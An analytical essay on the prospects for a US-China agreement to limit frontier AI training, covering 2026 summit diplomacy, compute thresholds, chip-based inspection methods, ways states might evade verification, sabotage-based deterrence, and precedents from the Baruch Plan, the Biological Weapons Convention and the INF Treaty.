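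Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence. On the same day he told other Pacific leaders that America opposed global regulation that could control or stifle it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later Bessent announced the one concrete result, an agreement between the presidents that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). One financial news site reported a broader deal on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance,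 *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but neither Bessent's account nor the official Chinese one mentions it.

None of these accounts describes a November session of the dialogue or any result from one. The session may have taken place quietly or been postponed. Trump and Xi were due to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

So the two governments share some language about the danger but haven't yet agreed on a limit. A country could keep a human in charge of every military operation and still train superintelligence as fast as its chips allowed. Trump's opposition to global rules also weakens the American version of premise 7, because a government that refuses to negotiate a limit can't cite the lack of one as proof that agreement is impossible.

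### How China has answered the Americans

Chinese state media treated Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to contain China. The charge that it is a Cold War tactic has some basis, since he would approach authoritarian governments last and tighten chip controls in the meantime.

Chinese officials make a similar complaint about American policy. In mid-November, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, answered that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (Zeng, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: The Two Sides Are in Communication About the Leaders' Meeting*, in Chinese). The same day, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Trump and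 Xi showed warmth toward each other three days later but left the chip dispute unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

China prefers the United Nations as the main forum, with the American dialogue alongside it, according to its foreign ministry in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make relations more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

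These statements make China sound readier for an agreement than America is, but they commit China to little. None includes an offer to cap the training of Chinese models or to admit foreign inspectors. Since China is behind, it would also gain from unenforced rules that slowed the leader. An American proposal to trade chips for inspections would be a better test of what Beijing wants, although chips may no longer be much of an incentive. Bessent says that Chinese firms have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to develop its own.

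Other governments have tried to bring the United States and China closer to an agreement. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limit on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight. China says it wants the UN to lead, but Trump had rejected global rules four days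 before Guterres spoke.

### What inspectors could count

Most proposals limit *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nobody can count "dangerous capability" directly, but a given amount of compute requires a certain quantity of chips and electricity.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run uses perhaps 40 percent. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. The table shows what a three-month training run would need.

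| Training run | Operations | H100 chips | Power | American homes using as much electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 225 megawatts | 190,000 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (Epoch AI's estimate) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 7 megawatts | 5,600 |
| A proposed treaty limit | 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | 370 |

A site like the one in the first row is very hard to hide because it needs new power lines or its own generators and gives off heat that satellites can detect. The second would fit in an ordinary industrial building, and the third could be in a basement.

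*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the limit in the last row. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The agreement would forbid training runs above the limit and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This is much stricter than a slowdown, because companies have already trained many models above the limit. A treaty that capped only the largest runs would be far easier to check.

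Counting chips would help with the smaller sites. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and three companies produce nearly all of the special memory the chips need. Inspectors could compare the factories' records with the chips they found in data centres to see whether any were missing. But the more chips China makes for itself, the less inspectors will learn from foreign companies' records, and they would need access to Chinese factories too. American export controls have encouraged China to build those factories, so a policy meant to preserve America's lead may make a later agreement harder to check.

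### What a state could hide

An algorithm fits on a memory stick, so satellites will not detect it if a laboratory finds a way to train equally capable models with half the computing power. The existing limit will then permit more dangerous models than before. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 160,000 chips now would need 20,000 in two years and 2,500 in four. A fixed limit would soon stop serving its purpose, so states would have to lower it regularly or restrict some research as well, and research is much harder to inspect.

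A state could also scatter its chips. Splitting 160,000 chips into groups of 16 would require 10,000 sites, which would have to exchange data constantly. Training this way would be slow, but methods for training over ordinary internet connections are improving. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters, so the method is still far from training frontier models.

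Even if China truthfully declared every chip it had, the count wouldn't show what the chips were being used for. The same hardware can answer customers' questions or train a new model, so chips could switch between permitted and forbidden work. Developers also increasingly train models by having them attempt millions of tasks, which looks much like ordinary use.

### What inspectors would do

The main studies of the problem describe much the same sequence.

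1. Each country declares its large data centres and how many chips they hold.
2. Inspectors visit, count the chips, and compare serial numbers with factory and sales records.
3. They attach monitoring devices, for example to the cables between groups of chips. Training a large model requires heavy traffic on these cables, so a cap on traffic can prevent it.
4. They check samples of the work. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips record occasional fingerprints of the model they are training. The developer must later produce a training history that matches, and inspectors can rerun parts of it.
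5. They search for undeclared sites with satellite pictures, electricity data and intelligence, and can demand to visit a suspicious building at short notice.
6. They interview staff in private and protect anyone who reports a violation.

The fourth step has to work without exposing the model. Inspectors could rerun the samples on a sealed computer that both sides had examined and that would report only whether the fingerprints matched. Each side would still worry that the other had tampered with the computer, and engineers haven't yet solved that problem.

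In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues describe six approaches that would be largely independent of one another. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. In the earlier model, where nobody can undo the cheating, restraint held if the other side had a 71 percent chance of finding out in time. With six independent approaches, each needs only a 19 percent chance of catching the cheater, since 1 − 0.81⁶ is about 0.72. But a government that plans to cheat will try to defeat all six at once, so the real chance of detection would be lower.

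Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually check rules on large-scale development, but warn that many of the tools don't exist yet or have never been tested against a determined opponent. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart add that access can often replace technology, since inspectors who can walk through a country's data centres need fewer devices. How soon checking could start therefore depends partly on how much intrusion each country will accept.

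Inspectors could begin counting chips within months of an agreement. Add-on monitoring devices are generally estimated to need a year or two of serious work, and secure chips several years. Designing a new chip takes two or three years, and the old ones stay in use. If the world's computing power doubles every year, secure chips will supply three-quarters of it two years after they replace the old kind on the market. It would therefore take four or five years before inspectors could rely mainly on secure chips. This timetable is a strong reason to fund the research before anyone agrees to a limit, as employees of the AI companies asked in their joint statement of July 2026.

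### Sabotage instead of inspection

A state that catches a cheater can restart its own programme, impose sanctions or cut off supplies. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They might start by bribing an insider or corrupting a training run, then attack power stations, and finally bomb the data centre. Knowing this should deter every state from trying. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that it already exists to some degree.

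Schmidt and Wang had both done a lot to promote the race, yet their paper warns that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would provoke the sabotage it describes. If that is right, rivals might stop the rapid push that defenders of speed recommend before it succeeds.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state earned 90 by racing alone and 60 under mutual restraint. If sabotage would leave the racer with 20, the threat of it deters racing only when the chance of success is above 30 ÷ 70, or about 43 percent. A rival with an 80 percent chance of noticing the project and a 50 percent chance of then stopping it has only a 40 percent chance of success, slightly too low to deter racing.

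Detecting a rival's progress is the hard part. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor indicators of how close a rival is to dominance, as DeepSeek's unexpected success with limited hardware showed. A state may miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. It may also spy more aggressively to learn more, which is itself provocative.

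Sabotage can also start a war. Suppose a state that does nothing about a racing rival gets a payoff of 18, as in the prisoner's dilemma, while successful sabotage restores the 60 of mutual restraint. If sabotage works half the time, failure without war leaves the state at 18, and war is worth 0, then attacking is better as long as the chance of war is below about 54 percent. A threat is more believable when the state making it would accept such odds, but a world where governments accept them isn't safe. Quiet sabotage carries less risk and may achieve less. The Stuxnet computer worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009. No war followed, and Iran soon replaced the machines.

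Deterrence therefore still requires verification. A government that wants to threaten only real violators needs to know who they are, and inspectors would be a cheaper and less provocative way to find out than spies. Sabotage makes more sense as a last resort for enforcing a treaty than as a replacement for one.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. Violators would face punishment that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing weapons first, and setting up controls later. That July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two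 bombs in the Pacific. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN commission approved the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan never took effect.

Stalin already had a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may never have intended to accept any plan. But the order of the steps gave him a good reason to refuse, because he would have had to open his country to inspectors while America still had its bombs and the knowledge of how to make them.

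AI has the same problem of sequence. America leads and would like to keep both its lead and the chip controls that protect it during a slowdown, and China has little reason to accept a permanent second place. But a freeze today would require China to give up much less than the Soviet Union would have in 1946, because the Soviet Union had no bomb, while Chinese companies already have models only months behind the best.

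### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, using a civilian pharmaceutical organisation as a front for much of the work. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and foreign governments that suspected the truth had no right to inspect the site. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, some 17 years after the treaty took effect. Restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could not survive cheating that stayed hidden for anywhere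 near that long.

This is a good precedent for defenders of speed, and it weakens the hope that a big secret AI project would leak quickly because so many people would know about it. Research on algorithms resembles biological research, since a few people in an ordinary building can do it and the same work has peaceful and dangerous uses. Training a frontier model is different. Anyone could buy a fermenter in 1975, but buying 160,000 AI chips requires the help of a few well-known companies, and running them takes a power station's worth of electricity. If AI progress comes to depend mainly on ideas, the comparison with biology will become more accurate, and an agreement will be much weaker.

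### The missile treaty that worked

In November 1981 the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe. The Soviets walked out two years later and returned in 1985, and in December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors.

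For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The Votkinsk factory was still making a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. The Americans could measure the containers that left the gate and X-ray part of some of them, so they could determine whether a banned missile was inside without seeing the whole design of the permitted one. AI inspectors would similarly need to check a training run without copying the model.

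The treaty is the best match for the physical side of AI. Advanced chips, like missiles, come from a small number of factories, and inspectors could monitor what leaves them. But missiles have no civilian use, while most AI chips are used for ordinary business, so limiting chips would cost both economies far more. Unlike stored missiles, a given stock of chips also becomes more powerful whenever someone finds a better algorithm.

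Inspections under the treaty worked until they stopped in 2001, and the serious accusation of cheating concerned what happened afterwards. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile from 2008 onwards, made the charge public in 2014, and left the treaty in 2019.

China was never a party to that treaty, but as a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention it has admitted foreign inspectors hundreds of times, including to working chemical plants.

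These cases support the claim that no government could safely rely on an AI limit tomorrow, because nobody has written the limit or built the inspection system. They don't support the broader claim that states can never limit a dangerous technology or check each other. The missile talks took six years, and AI may advance too quickly to allow that much time. Each month without preparation delays the date when a government could safely rely on a limit.

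Rival states can start testing ways to check each other before any limit binds them. In 1974 Washington and Moscow signed a treaty capping the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States wouldn't ratify it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the summer of 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a real explosion. Two years later both agreed on how to check the cap, and the treaty came into force. America and China could each open one data centre to the other's engineers in the same way and find out whether the monitoring devices work before either has promised to slow down.
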